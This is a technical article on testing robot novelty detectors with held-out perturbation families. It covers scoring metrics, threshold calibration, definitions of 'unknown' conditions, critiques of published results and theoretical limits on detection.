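# Evaluating robot novelty detectors with held-out perturbation families

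## How robot novelty detectors work and how they are scored

A robot novelty detector is a program that runs alongside a robot's controller, scores how far the current situation departs from recordings of normal operation, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers want one because many robots now run on a learned policy, which is a controller, usually a neural network, trained to turn observations such as camera images and joint angles into actions. Some policies learn by imitating human demonstrations, and others by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Both kinds of training cover a limited range of conditions. Outside that range, the policy keeps producing actions, and its output may not show that they no longer make sense. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives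 the example of robot arms trained in a lab or a simulator and then used in people's homes, which never quite match the training environment. An alarm gives the robot a chance to stop, call a person or switch to a safer controller.

Novelty detectors are awkward to test because they are meant to catch conditions that nobody foresaw ("unknown unknowns"), but the test designer has to choose which conditions to include. Researchers usually disturb the robot or a simulation of it in several ways, such as adding sensor noise or simulating a stuck motor. Some also keep whole kinds of disturbance out of the detector's development and use them in the test to stand in for unforeseen conditions. How much such a test shows depends partly on what the detector computes and what the reported scores measure.

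### From normal data to an alarm

Many detectors learn only from normal data, which are recordings of the robot under conditions the detector should accept. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for training without examples of failure: provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and the range of possible failures is too large to label. The detector therefore needs a model of normal data. One natural choice is a dynamics model, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. Its predictions are accurate in familiar conditions but become inaccurate when, for example, the robot has picked up a heavy load or lost a motor.

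Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector on this idea and tested it on simulated robots. They first let a trained policy perform its task for 50 undisturbed runs and stored each state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. Forty-five runs went into training the dynamics model, and five stayed aside for setting the threshold. The model consists of five networks, each trained on a different resample of the data, and each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state instead of a single guess. At every time step the detector draws 200 samples from each network and compares all 1,000 predictions with the state that actually followed. The score is the error of the best one:

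$$h_t = \min_{i} \; \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left( \hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1,j} - s_{t+1,j} \right)^2$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the observed next state, $\hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1}$ is the $i$-th prediction of it, and $d$ is the number of variables in the state. Taking the minimum means that a step counts as normal if just one of the 1,000 predictions is good. The minimum worked better in their tests than the mean, the median or the maximum.

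Their main threshold is the highest score from the five runs set aside, and any later step that scores at least that high raises an alarm. In one example, an outside force starts pushing on a simulated arm after 50 steps, and most of the prediction errors jump at that point.

Other detectors keep this pipeline and change the score. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a model to predict camera images and joint readings, and used its uncertainty about the prediction as one of their scores. But when Haider and colleagues scored steps by uncertainty, measured as the spread of their 1,000 predictions, instead of by error, the detector fell to chance level on two of four tasks, probably because the five networks often made the same wrong prediction with the same confidence.

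A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar situation, so novelty does not always lead to failure. Römer and colleagues object that a pure novelty detector will still raise an alarm in such cases. Their system waits until the policy's actions also become uncertain. Whether an alarm in a new but harmless situation counts as correct depends on how the test labels that situation, so the same behaviour can score differently in two papers.

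### Counting alarms

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 80% of disturbed runs and on 10% of normal runs. The table shows its results in three tests with invented numbers of runs.

| Test | Disturbed runs | Alarms on disturbed runs | Normal runs | Alarms on normal runs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 0.84 |
| B | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.57 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.14 |

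The detection rate is the share of disturbed runs that set off an alarm, 0.80 in every row. The false alarm rate is the share of normal runs that set off an alarm, 0.10 in every row. Both rates can be calculated over time steps instead of runs, which makes a large difference. If each normal step had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, more than 99% of normal runs lasting 500 steps would contain at least one false alarm.

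F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of all alarms that come from disturbed runs. It is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

In test A, 80 of 90 alarms are genuine. In test C only 8 of 108 are, and F1 falls sharply, although the detector behaves as before. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) proved in *Anomaly Detection* that, in general, adding anomalies to a test with a fixed threshold leaves the detection rate unchanged but raises precision, so F1 must rise.

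They also showed how large this effect can be on Kddcup, a public collection of network traffic records. A standard detector had an F1 of 0.102 under the textbook procedure. Moving the anomalies from the training portion into the test portion, and setting the threshold on the test portion, gave 0.762. Shrinking the test portion from 20% to 5% of the data, which removed normal cases but no anomalies, gave 0.940, and picking the threshold that maximised F1 gave 0.971. AUROC stayed near 0.735 throughout.

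AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the share of anomalies, which is the main reason Fourure and colleagues recommend it. It also requires no threshold, which is a weakness for robots because a real alarm needs one. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) applied a version of the Haider detector to a simulated moon lander whose movements suddenly became larger than normal. The detector's AUROC was 0.927, but with the threshold set at the highest score from normal data, the alarm was nearly useless. It first sounded an average of 297 steps after the disturbance began, out of a possible 334 (a run with no alarm counted as 334).

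Testers often also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection. They lower the threshold until 95% of the anomalous cases score above it, then measure the share of normal cases that also do. A perfect detector gets 0, and one that guesses at random gets about 0.95. In the lander example the rate was 0.170, so catching 95% of the disturbed steps would also trigger false alarms on 17% of the normal ones. Setting this threshold requires scores from anomalous cases, so nobody can set it in advance for a disturbance they have never recorded.

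Timing can distort AUROC too. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, points out that the errors of learned models tend to rise late in a run, especially near contacts, whether or not anything is wrong. If the disturbance always starts partway through, a detector can get a high AUROC simply because its score rises over time. Mittag and colleagues checked for this by labelling the later part of undisturbed runs as anomalous. One of their eight detectors reached an AUROC of 0.812 on these runs. When they compared disturbed steps only with the same time steps of undisturbed runs, that detector's average AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.539.

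### Calibrating the threshold on normal runs

Haider and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score in five held-out normal runs. This rule is flawed because the highest score tends to grow with the amount of data. Runs on one task lasted 1,000 steps, against 150 or 200 on the others, so they contained more stray peaks and the threshold ended up too high. F1 on that task was 0.60, and using the average normal score as the threshold would have raised it to 0.83. On the other three tasks, the maximum worked better than the average.

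Conformal calibration is a more principled way to choose the threshold because it limits the probability of a false alarm without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. For example, we can record the highest score from each of 19 normal runs and set the threshold at the largest of those scores. If a new normal run is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that every ordering of the 20 runs is equally probable, then each run is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run exceeds the threshold only if it scores higher than the other 19, which has a probability of at most 1/20, or 5%.

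In general, with $n$ normal runs and a tolerated false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ this gives $k = 19$, the highest score. For $n = 18$ it also gives $k = 19$, but there are only 18 scores, so 18 runs are too few for a 5% guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses the plain quantile of the calibration scores without the $n+1$ correction, and so treats its false alarm level as approximate. With 19 runs, the usual interpolated 95% quantile is just above the second-highest score, so the chance of a false alarm can approach 10%.

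Because each run contributes one number, the bound covers a false alarm at any moment of the run and holds however strongly the time steps within a run depend on each other. However, the 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. If runs are independent draws from the same conditions, the chance that a set of 19 gives the detector an actual false alarm rate above 10% is $0.9^{19}$, about 13.5%. With a larger number of normal runs, the actual rate varies less from set to set.

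The larger worry is that deployment data may not be exchangeable with the calibration data. Ward and colleagues, who calibrate in this way on a real two-armed robot, warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour shift the data after calibration, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a robot-policy monitor calibrated on familiar tasks and run on new ones, where exchangeability holds only approximately.

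Even when the guarantee holds perfectly, it does not ensure that the detector catches disturbed runs. A detector that ignores the robot and gives every run a random score still keeps false alarms at 5% when calibrated on 19 normal runs, but it catches only about 5% of disturbed runs, whatever the disturbance. Good detection has to come from the score, and the only way to find out whether a score responds to a disturbance is to test it on runs with that disturbance.

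### Kinds and sizes of disturbance

Disturbances fall into two kinds. In a sensory anomaly, the observation changes while the physics stays the same, as when a camera lens gets dirty or a joint sensor reads two degrees too high. In a dynamics anomaly, the physics changes, so the same action in the same state leads somewhere else, as when a floor becomes slippery. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, but they and Haider and colleagues call the second kind "semantic". The term "dynamics anomaly" avoids confusion with the rest of machine learning, where a semantic anomaly is usually an object of a new class. Faults in carrying out an action, such as a motor that delivers half the commanded force, are also dynamics anomalies. Haider and colleagues argue that altering an action after the policy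 has chosen it changes how the system responds, because the action helps determine the next state.

A perturbation family is a narrower group of disturbances that all come from one mechanism or from varying one factor. Sensor noise and lighting are both families. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. For example, Ward and colleagues tested four changes to a blue block in a simulated pushing task: colouring it orange, colouring it green, halving its friction and removing its friction. They count these as four failure modes, but grouping them by mechanism gives two families, colour and friction, with two settings each.

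Severity is the size of a disturbance within its family, and it can matter as much as the family. In the lander test, Mittag and colleagues multiplied each change of state by a factor. The detector's AUROC was 0.608, not far above chance, at a factor of 1.15, and rose to the 0.927 reported above at a factor of 2.2. Haider and colleagues found a similar gap. Their detector scored between 0.47 and 0.58 on the four tasks for changes of about 1%, and between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe changes of up to 100%. They regard the misses on small changes as mostly acceptable because the policy performed about as well as before. That seems reasonable, but it means the detector is judged mainly on the severe settings, which the researchers picked by hand so that each would visibly affect the policy without ruining it.

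The score also depends on which perturbation families are tested. Haider and colleagues ran their detector on four sensor faults from an earlier set of tests, which Danesh and Fern (2021) designed in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the AUROC was 1.00 for random noise, 0.96 for a calibration failure, 0.89 for a sensor shutdown and 0.57 for slow sensor drift. The average is about 0.85, but it would have been 0.95 if the tests had not included drift. It is therefore unclear how well a detection rate on chosen disturbances predicts detection of disturbances that nobody chose.

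## What makes a test condition unknown

Suppose a researcher builds a novelty detector from recordings of a robot arm in a clean workshop, then fogs the camera lens and counts the alarms. The fog is new to the detector because the recordings contain none, but the researcher chose it and decided how much to apply. Calling the fog "unknown" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether it was unknown to the detector or to the researcher, and at which stage of the work.

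A test condition can be unknown to the policy, the detector, the people who built the detector or the people who designed the test. The stage of development at which it is unknown also matters, because a condition can influence a detector that never trained on it. If the developers try three novelty scores on foggy runs and keep the one that works best, they have fitted the detector to fog, even though its training data contain none.

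### Five grades

The table sets out five requirements that a test condition might meet, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Grade | What the condition must be absent from | How fog would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from training | The data from which the detector learns | Some of the recordings contain fog |
| Absent from thresholding | The data that fix the alarm threshold | The developers lower the threshold until foggy runs raise an alarm |
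| Absent from design | Every comparison used to choose the detector, its input features and its settings | The developers keep the score that did best on foggy runs |
| Absent from pretraining | The data behind any ready-made model inside the detector | An image network inside the detector learned from web photographs, some of them foggy |
| Unimagined | The thoughts of everyone who designed the test | Someone plans a test with fog |

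These requirements are separate. For example, a condition nobody imagined may still resemble something in a huge collection of web photographs. If a detector learns only from normal data, every disturbance meets the first grade, so "the detector never trained on these anomalies" is a weak claim.

A held-out family can reach the first three grades if the researchers lock its runs away until they have fixed everything about the detector. Absence from design is easy to lose, since it takes only one look at the test results followed by one changed setting. (Thresholds can leak in the same way.)

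It is harder to establish that a test condition was absent from pretraining. Developers who train every part of the detector on their own recordings can check, but those who build on a commercial model usually can't search its training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with language models in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They had difficulty finding failures that were unfamiliar to off-the-shelf models trained on vast safety datasets, so they trained their own monitors on a restricted set.

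No planned test can reach the fifth grade, because someone must already have imagined a perturbation family to name it, choose its severities and produce it. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, admit that their own test disturbances "turn into known unknowns as soon as they are defined". They still use them as examples of unknown unknowns, arguing that the policy was not trained on them and that nobody can run a test on real unknown unknowns.

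A test can come closer to using unknown conditions in three ways. A separate team can design it, so that the detector's developers have not imagined the conditions, although the other team has. A program can draw random combinations of settings that nobody pictured in advance, but people still wrote the list it draws from. A genuine surprise can also occur during a test, such as a cable snagging on the table, but nobody planned that run, and a snagged cable is a known problem in later runs.

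A detector's score on a foggy image doesn't depend on whether anyone thought of fog beforehand. A held-out family can therefore give real evidence about that family if it meets the other four requirements, even if it fails the fifth, that nobody anticipated the condition. But no planned test can provide a fair sample of the conditions people fail to think of, because someone thought of every family in it.

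### Four hard cases

The grades are easy to apply to fog. Other disturbances are partly new and partly familiar.

Suppose the developers chose their detector using sensor noise of up to one degree on each joint angle, and the test uses three degrees. No earlier stage used that setting, but the mechanism is still sensor noise, so the test condition is best described as a familiar family at a new severity. Calling it unknown would usually overstate how well the detector handles unknown conditions, because larger disturbances tend to be easier to detect, as they were in the lander tests of Mittag and colleagues.

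A new distractor object, such as a red mug next to the block that the robot should push, may or may not count as unknown, depending on how broadly one defines the perturbation family. If the developers tried a bowl and a book during design, the mug is another example from a family they have already used. If they never put an extra object in view, the whole family is absent from design. Either way, a pretrained image network inside the detector has very probably processed pictures of mugs. This pretraining could make the mug easier to detect if the network represents mugs and blocks very differently, or harder if the network has learned to ignore background clutter.

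With a delayed sensor, no single reading looks wrong. Suppose a joint swings back and forth once every 100 time steps, so that its angle is $x_t = \sin(2\pi t/100)$, and the action $a_t$ is the commanded change $x_{t+1} - x_t$. A fault then delays the readings by five steps, so the detector receives $o_t = x_{t-5}$. Over a full swing, the delayed readings take exactly the same values as normal ones. But a dynamics model that has learned to add the action to the current reading will predict $o_t + a_t$, and its error is

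$$o_{t+1} - (o_t + a_t) = a_{t-5} - a_t$$

The delay causes an error of up to $2\sin(5\pi/100) \approx 0.31$ times the largest action. If the robot keeps swinging as before, a detector that checks transitions gets a clear signal, but one that compares single readings with recorded ones gets none. A policy that reacts to late readings may overshoot, which makes the readings themselves unusual. A delay can be absent from all the earlier data and still be indistinguishable from normal operation in the features that a particular detector uses.

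The last case is two known faults at once. Suppose the developers have tested a joint sensor that reads two degrees too high and, separately, a joint that sags by two degrees under load. When both faults occur, the sensor gives the reading expected from a healthy arm, although the real arm hangs too low. A detector that catches either fault alone could miss the pair. Ten familiar faults form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so developers will rarely have tried them all, and a test can reasonably withhold some combinations. Success on withheld pairs is evidence about how the detector handles interactions between known faults, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a mechanism the developers never tried.

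### Rival definitions

Whether a condition is new also depends on what one compares, as the delayed sensor shows. The 2024 paper by Haider and colleagues gives several definitions of "unknown" for reinforcement-learning robots. Under the strictest, any state, transition or whole run that did not occur in training is unknown. This definition allows strict guarantees about behaviour in known conditions, but it rules out any generalisation. With continuous joint angles, practically every new run would count as unknown.

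Under their looser definitions, a situation is known if it is similar enough to those seen in training. Similarity can mean the distance between single states or whole sequences of states, or how well a model of the training process still predicts what happens next. It can also refer to physical parameters such as friction, the meaning of a scene, expected reward or the task itself. Under the definition based on physical parameters, the three-degree noise above would be a new value of an old parameter.

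Researchers built one detector on single states, one on sequences and one on predicted transitions to see whether the choice matters. They ran all three on a simulated arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 undisturbed runs. The researchers then tested five changes, with 100 runs of each: a box twice as large in each dimension, a box 20 times heavier, a sphere in place of the box, a box near the edge of the table and a box moving at constant speed. The policy succeeded in only 14 runs with the large box, but in 89 with the box near the edge. The researchers set the thresholds using only undisturbed runs, so the five conditions were absent from both training and thresholding.

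Detectors based on the different definitions had similar average AUROCs (0.90, 0.89 and 0.90), but they differed in how often they raised an alarm early enough to prevent the robot from dropping the box. With the heavy box, which looks like any other until the arm tries to move it, the transition detector was in time for 43% of the drops and the single-state detector for 10%. With the box near the table's edge, an unusual position that involves familiar physics, the single-state detector was in time for 92% and the transition detector for 75%, although only 12 runs had a drop. Each detector was better at the kind of novelty its own definition describes, so the choice of disturbances partly determines which detector does best.

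Haider and colleagues also sort unknowns by cause, using terms that differ from the grades above. They call a change in the environment after training an unknown unknown. A part of the unchanged environment that the policy never explored is a known unknown, because more training could have revealed it. Oddly, this makes a rare jam that nobody has thought of a known unknown, while a heavy box that the researchers built for their own test is an unknown unknown. The safety standard ISO 21448, on which they draw, is closer to ordinary usage. As they describe it, its unknown unknowns are input conditions that nobody considered at design time and that could lead to harm.

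Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, propose something quite different. They start from the usual idea of scenarios that occur in deployment but were absent from development and testing. They then add that such scenarios come from changes in a system's dynamics without any shift in the distribution of the data. Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, an unsigned online summary of the paper, gives a formal version. In a stretch of recording $W$, the distribution of readings $P_t(x)$ stays close to the overall distribution $P(x)$, while the coefficients $\omega$ of the equations that generate the readings change over time:

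$$P_t(x) \approx P(x) \ \text{ for all } t \in W, \qquad \omega(t) \neq \omega(t+\tau)$$

The delayed joint sensor is roughly this kind of fault. But the two parts of the definition can conflict. By the second part, a sensor delay is an unknown unknown even to an engineer who has tested such delays for ten years. A disturbance that turned every camera image green would not qualify, even if nobody had ever imagined it, because it shifts the data.

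The claim that these scenarios are not out of distribution also depends on which distribution one means. If the dynamics have changed in the states that the robot visits, the combinations of state, action and next state must have changed too, even if each reading looks normal on its own. A dynamics-model detector checks those combinations. The second part of the definition describes a real and difficult class of faults, but they would be better called hidden dynamics changes, because this part of the definition doesn't concern what anybody knew.

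Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks on their definition. The training data contain ordinary anomalies but none of the hidden changes, and the test data contain both. According to Paper Notes, six of the benchmarks are synthetic, including sets for drones and automated insulin delivery. The other two use real data, covering a blocked tube in a drug delivery device and epileptic seizures in brain recordings. None of the eight benchmarks evaluates a learned robot policy.

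Their complaint about earlier results is persuasive. Many published scores rely on point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags a single step in it. Others rely on thresholds tuned on the test data. With both, Banerjee and Gupta report, even methods with no training can match or beat the established ones, and without them the established methods get much worse on the new benchmarks. Their own method, SPIE-AD, estimates the coefficients of the system's equations from each stretch of data and raises an alarm when these leave their normal range. The abstract says that it beats the alternatives on all eight benchmarks but gives no scores. Paper Notes lists F1 scores for six of them, all without point adjustment and on a scale of 0 to 100:

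| Benchmark | Data | SPIE-AD | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAVEMA | Synthetic | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| UAVSimG | Synthetic | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| F8Stuck | Synthetic | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| AIDCartridge | Synthetic | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Medtronic | Real | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy | Real | 69.0 | 33.1 |

These are second-hand figures and deserve some caution. If they are right, the advantage is usually large, but the 80.3 on F8Stuck is awkward for the view that methods based on distribution shift have nothing to work with. (Part of that score may come from the ordinary anomalies in the test set.)

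The conditions in such a benchmark are absent from training by construction. According to Paper Notes, the developers also set the alarm range and other settings on training data alone, which would meet the thresholding requirement. Absence from design is more doubtful, because SPIE-AD detects changed coefficients and the test conditions are defined by changed coefficients. None of the conditions is unimagined, since somebody programmed the synthetic faults and doctors have long known about seizures. The benchmark is also public, so even if a condition was absent from one team's design, later teams can study it before developing their own detectors.

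### "Unknown failures" in robot papers

Several recent papers on robots that learn by imitation claim to detect unknown failures, or to detect failures without failure data. They count an alarm as correct when the policy then fails at its task, so their target is failure rather than novelty, but their use of "unknown" raises the same questions.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, which combines two detectors. The robot's policy plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the beginning and then plans again. The first detector measures how much successive plans differ where they overlap, and raises an alarm when the accumulated difference passes a threshold. The second sends video of the robot to a commercial vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, and asks whether the task is still on course. The researchers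 set the first detector's threshold using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for a real one.

Sentinel's developers report that it detects over 97% of unknown failures. To create novel conditions in two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and closing a box, they varied the objects' size and proportions beyond those in the demonstrations. In a third simulated task, covering an object with a blanket, and in the real one, pushing a chair under a table, they varied the object's starting position and orientation. They chose these changes but did not script what the policy would then do wrong. The 97% figure covers failures of a few policies under changes of size and pose, plus some failures in ordinary conditions, and does not show how well Sentinel would detect failures caused by a loose camera or a worn gripper.

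On one set of box-closing runs, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41% when the box changed. Sentinel caught all the failures and raised no alarm on 87% of the successful runs. When the robot moved steadily but did the wrong thing, the plan-comparison detector caught only 44% of failures, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%. On the real chair task, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Ten failures are too few for much confidence, because a detector that catches 75% of such failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

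The vision-language model also makes the pretraining requirement almost impossible to check, since chairs and tables are among the most photographed objects. On the chair task, the model alone caught 90% of failures with no false alarms, which was better than it did in simulation. Agia and colleagues suggest this may be because real images are closer than rendered ones to what the model can handle. They also expect it to do worse on scenes that look unlike its training data. If they are right, part of the detector's success comes from familiarity with the scene, and it should do worse in the strange conditions where people most want an alarm.

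The test tasks also seem to have influenced the design. The results use GPT-4o for closing the box and Claude for covering the object, and the researchers took a majority vote over several prompts only in the covering task, where they found it necessary. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the approach as needing neither failure data nor task-specific supervision. This is a fair description of the training, but the prompt for the chair task specifies that the chair should move in a fairly straight line without rotating, which provides a good deal of information about how the task might go wrong.

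In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a system for detecting failures without knowing beforehand what they might be. It learns a score from successful runs and then calibrates a threshold on it. Averaged over the scores they tried, the best balanced accuracy in simulation was about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. One of the tests consists of 150 runs of a task in its ordinary, in-distribution setting. Any failures in those runs are absent from the detector's training data, but no new condition caused them. A detector can therefore learn without failure data and still not be tested on anything novel.

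FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, also calibrates its thresholds only on successful runs. It was tested on five tasks. The sorting and stacking tasks vary block size and target position, the rope task varies the rope's starting shape and twist, and the other two use the T-block and chair data from the Sentinel tests. The T-block and chair conditions were already public when FIPER appeared. On average, FIPER detected about 91% of failures and raised an alarm on 35% of successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78.

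The difficulty is that the researchers chose the settings using results from the test environments. FIPER adds up its scores over a sliding window, and they considered window lengths from 1 to 50 steps and three types of threshold. For each method, they kept the values that did best across all the test environments on a measure that rewards early and correct alarms. Computing that measure requires knowing which runs failed, so the failures influenced the design even though they weren't used in training or calibration. The researchers tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison between methods is still reasonably fair. The 0.78 is probably somewhat optimistic as a forecast for a new task, and only fresh data could show by how much.

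Settings like these can have a large effect. On the T-block task, Agia and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of over 90% for their plan-comparison detector, whereas Römer and colleagues measured 71% using the Sentinel data for that task. Römer and colleagues ran the detector differently, averaging over ten threshold levels and favouring settings that gave early alarms. Even so, a gap of about 20 points under the same kind of disturbance is large enough that readers need to know whether the developers chose the settings after seeing the test failures.

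## Why no detector can be rated against every possible novelty

Suppose a team avoids all of these problems. They fix every setting in advance, test on families that they kept out of every earlier stage, and measure a detection rate of 80%. That rate describes those families, mixed in the proportions the test used. No figure exists for the share of all possible novelties that the detector would catch, partly because every useful detector has blind spots, and partly because nothing determines how much weight each kind of novelty should get.

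### The region a detector accepts

A detector with a threshold raises an alarm only when an input falls outside its acceptance region. This region must contain nearly all normal data, or the detector would raise frequent false alarms. A new condition whose inputs stay inside the region will never raise an alarm, regardless of how strange its cause is or how much damage it does.

For example, suppose a robot's camera freezes and keeps delivering its last image, an ordinary view of the workbench. A detector that scores each frame separately gives every copy the same low score it gave the original, so it never raises an alarm, even though the robot can no longer see what is happening. A bigger network or more training data wouldn't help, because the image is normal. Lowering the threshold enough to flag it would make the detector flag other ordinary views of the workbench too.

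A detector can catch a frozen camera image by comparing successive frames, since sensor noise makes live images differ slightly even when nothing moves. This check would miss a fault that replays the last ten seconds in a loop, except perhaps at the join. Comparing the images with the joint angles would expose the loop, because the arm in the picture would no longer move with the motors. But each added check removes only a blind spot that somebody has thought of, and every detector has blind spots unless it flags everything.

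The choice of weights matters just as much. Suppose a sensor's normal readings spread evenly between 0 and 10, and ten possible faults each confine the readings, still evenly spread, to a different band of width 1. A detector that raises an alarm above 9 has a false alarm rate of 10%. It catches every instance of the top-band fault and none of the others, so if the ten faults count equally, its detection rate is 10%. Any other alarm region would also have a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, because an equal mixture of the ten faults has the same distribution as normal data. But if the top-band fault makes up 90% of the test, the first detector's detection rate is 90%.

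Both scores are correct. A detection rate over several conditions is a weighted average,

$$D = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the detection rate on condition $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. It has no value until somebody supplies the list of conditions and the weights.

### How far new data differ from normal data

The acceptance region limits what one detector can do against many conditions. Even against a single condition, the best any detector can do depends on how much the new data differ from normal data.

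Let $P$ be the distribution of normal data, $Q$ the distribution of data under the new condition, and $A$ the set of inputs that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is $P(A)$ and the detection rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B \, |Q(B) - P(B)|$$

Since $A$ is one of the sets $B$ in this definition, it follows immediately that

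$$Q(A) - P(A) \le d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance is 0.2 and the false alarm rate is 5%, the detection rate can be at most 25%. For example, a worn belt might cause a joint's readings to fall in a high band 25% of the time instead of the normal 5%, without changing the relative frequencies of the other readings. A detector that raises an alarm in that band reaches the 25% limit, and no detector that uses single readings can do better at the same false alarm rate.

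The distance depends on what the detector observes. If successive readings were independent, a detector could look at 20 at a time and raise an alarm when at least four fell in the high band. Its false alarm rate would be 1.6% and its detection rate 77%. (Real readings taken milliseconds apart are far from independent, so the gain would be smaller.)

The frozen camera is a more extreme case. If it freezes at random moments, frozen images collected over many runs have the same distribution as live ones, so the distance between the two distributions of single frames is zero. A single-frame detector therefore catches a freeze only if the frozen image was already raising a false alarm. The distance is close to 1 for pairs of successive frames, because live pairs almost never match exactly.

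A large distance doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a good detector. Suppose the camera always freezes on the same view of the workbench. The distance is then practically 1, because a detector could flag only that image. But nobody with only normal data would know which image to flag.

### What the formal results prove

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a formal version of the blind-spot argument in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Their theorem covers any rule that converts a single input into a single score, even one that uses the exact distribution of normal data. Its main assumption is that different inputs share a score with positive probability. The proof constructs new distributions by changing the relative probabilities of inputs that share a score, which leaves the distribution of scores exactly the same as for normal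 data. The detection rate on these new distributions therefore equals the false alarm rate at every threshold.

In their example, normal data consist of two independent Gaussian quantities centred on zero, which could be the position errors of two joints. The score is the probability density, which measures how thickly normal data cluster around a point and here depends only on the point's distance from zero. A fault that made the two errors always have the same sign, so that (1, −2) became (1, 2), would leave every distance, and therefore every score, unchanged. The density score would also miss a fault that made the two errors identical while preserving the distance, although a detector that compared the two errors would catch this every time with no false alarms.

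The theorem applies to scores computed from one input at a time, though that input can be the recording of a whole run. It shows that every such score misses some conditions, but not that those conditions ever occur on a real robot.

Zhang and colleagues also show that if new inputs never coincide with possible normal ones, the exact density separates the two perfectly, because it is zero for every new input. They therefore blame many practical failures on badly estimated densities. For example, networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles often assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. A small estimation error can cause this kind of failure. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 novel ones, and the model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the novel images. Each novel image then has a probability of one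 in a million, slightly more than any normal image, even though the model would generate a novel image only 1% of the time.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble goes deeper than estimation, because density depends on how one writes down the data. If an invertible function $f$ converts a reading $x$ into $z = f(x)$, the density changes to

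$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose a sensor gives readings between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. A reading of 0.9 has density 1.8 and a reading of 0.1 has density 0.2, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If the software stores $x^4$ instead, the densities become about 0.6 and 50, and now 0.9 looks more anomalous. Both versions contain the same information, and both densities are exact. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of this kind can give the points almost any ranking.

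They also construct an image that is almost entirely near-black, with a few white pixels that people would pick out as anomalies. But the near-black pixels spread over many shades and the white ones occupy a tiny range of colours, so both have the same density, and a density detector flags only a particular dark grey.

Le Lan and Dinh's proofs assume continuous data whose density is positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues object that no change of units can make an input look normal if it is impossible under normal conditions. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even slight Gaussian noise makes every input possible. Both points are right, but the resulting overlap between normal and anomalous inputs can be so small that the total variation distance between their distributions stays close to 1. A nearly perfect detector then exists, though thresholding the density may not produce it. One remedy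 is to divide the normal density by a second density that describes anomalies, since the ratio doesn't depend on the units. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that this requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

Collecting more normal data does not remove the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues studied algorithms that see only normal examples and then choose a detector from a given class (*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, 2022, and at greater length in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2024). They call detection learnable if, as examples accumulate, the chosen detector's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the class, at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of normal and novel data. They prove that no algorithm can achieve this when all combinations are permitted, unless every detector in the class raises alarms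 on the same inputs.

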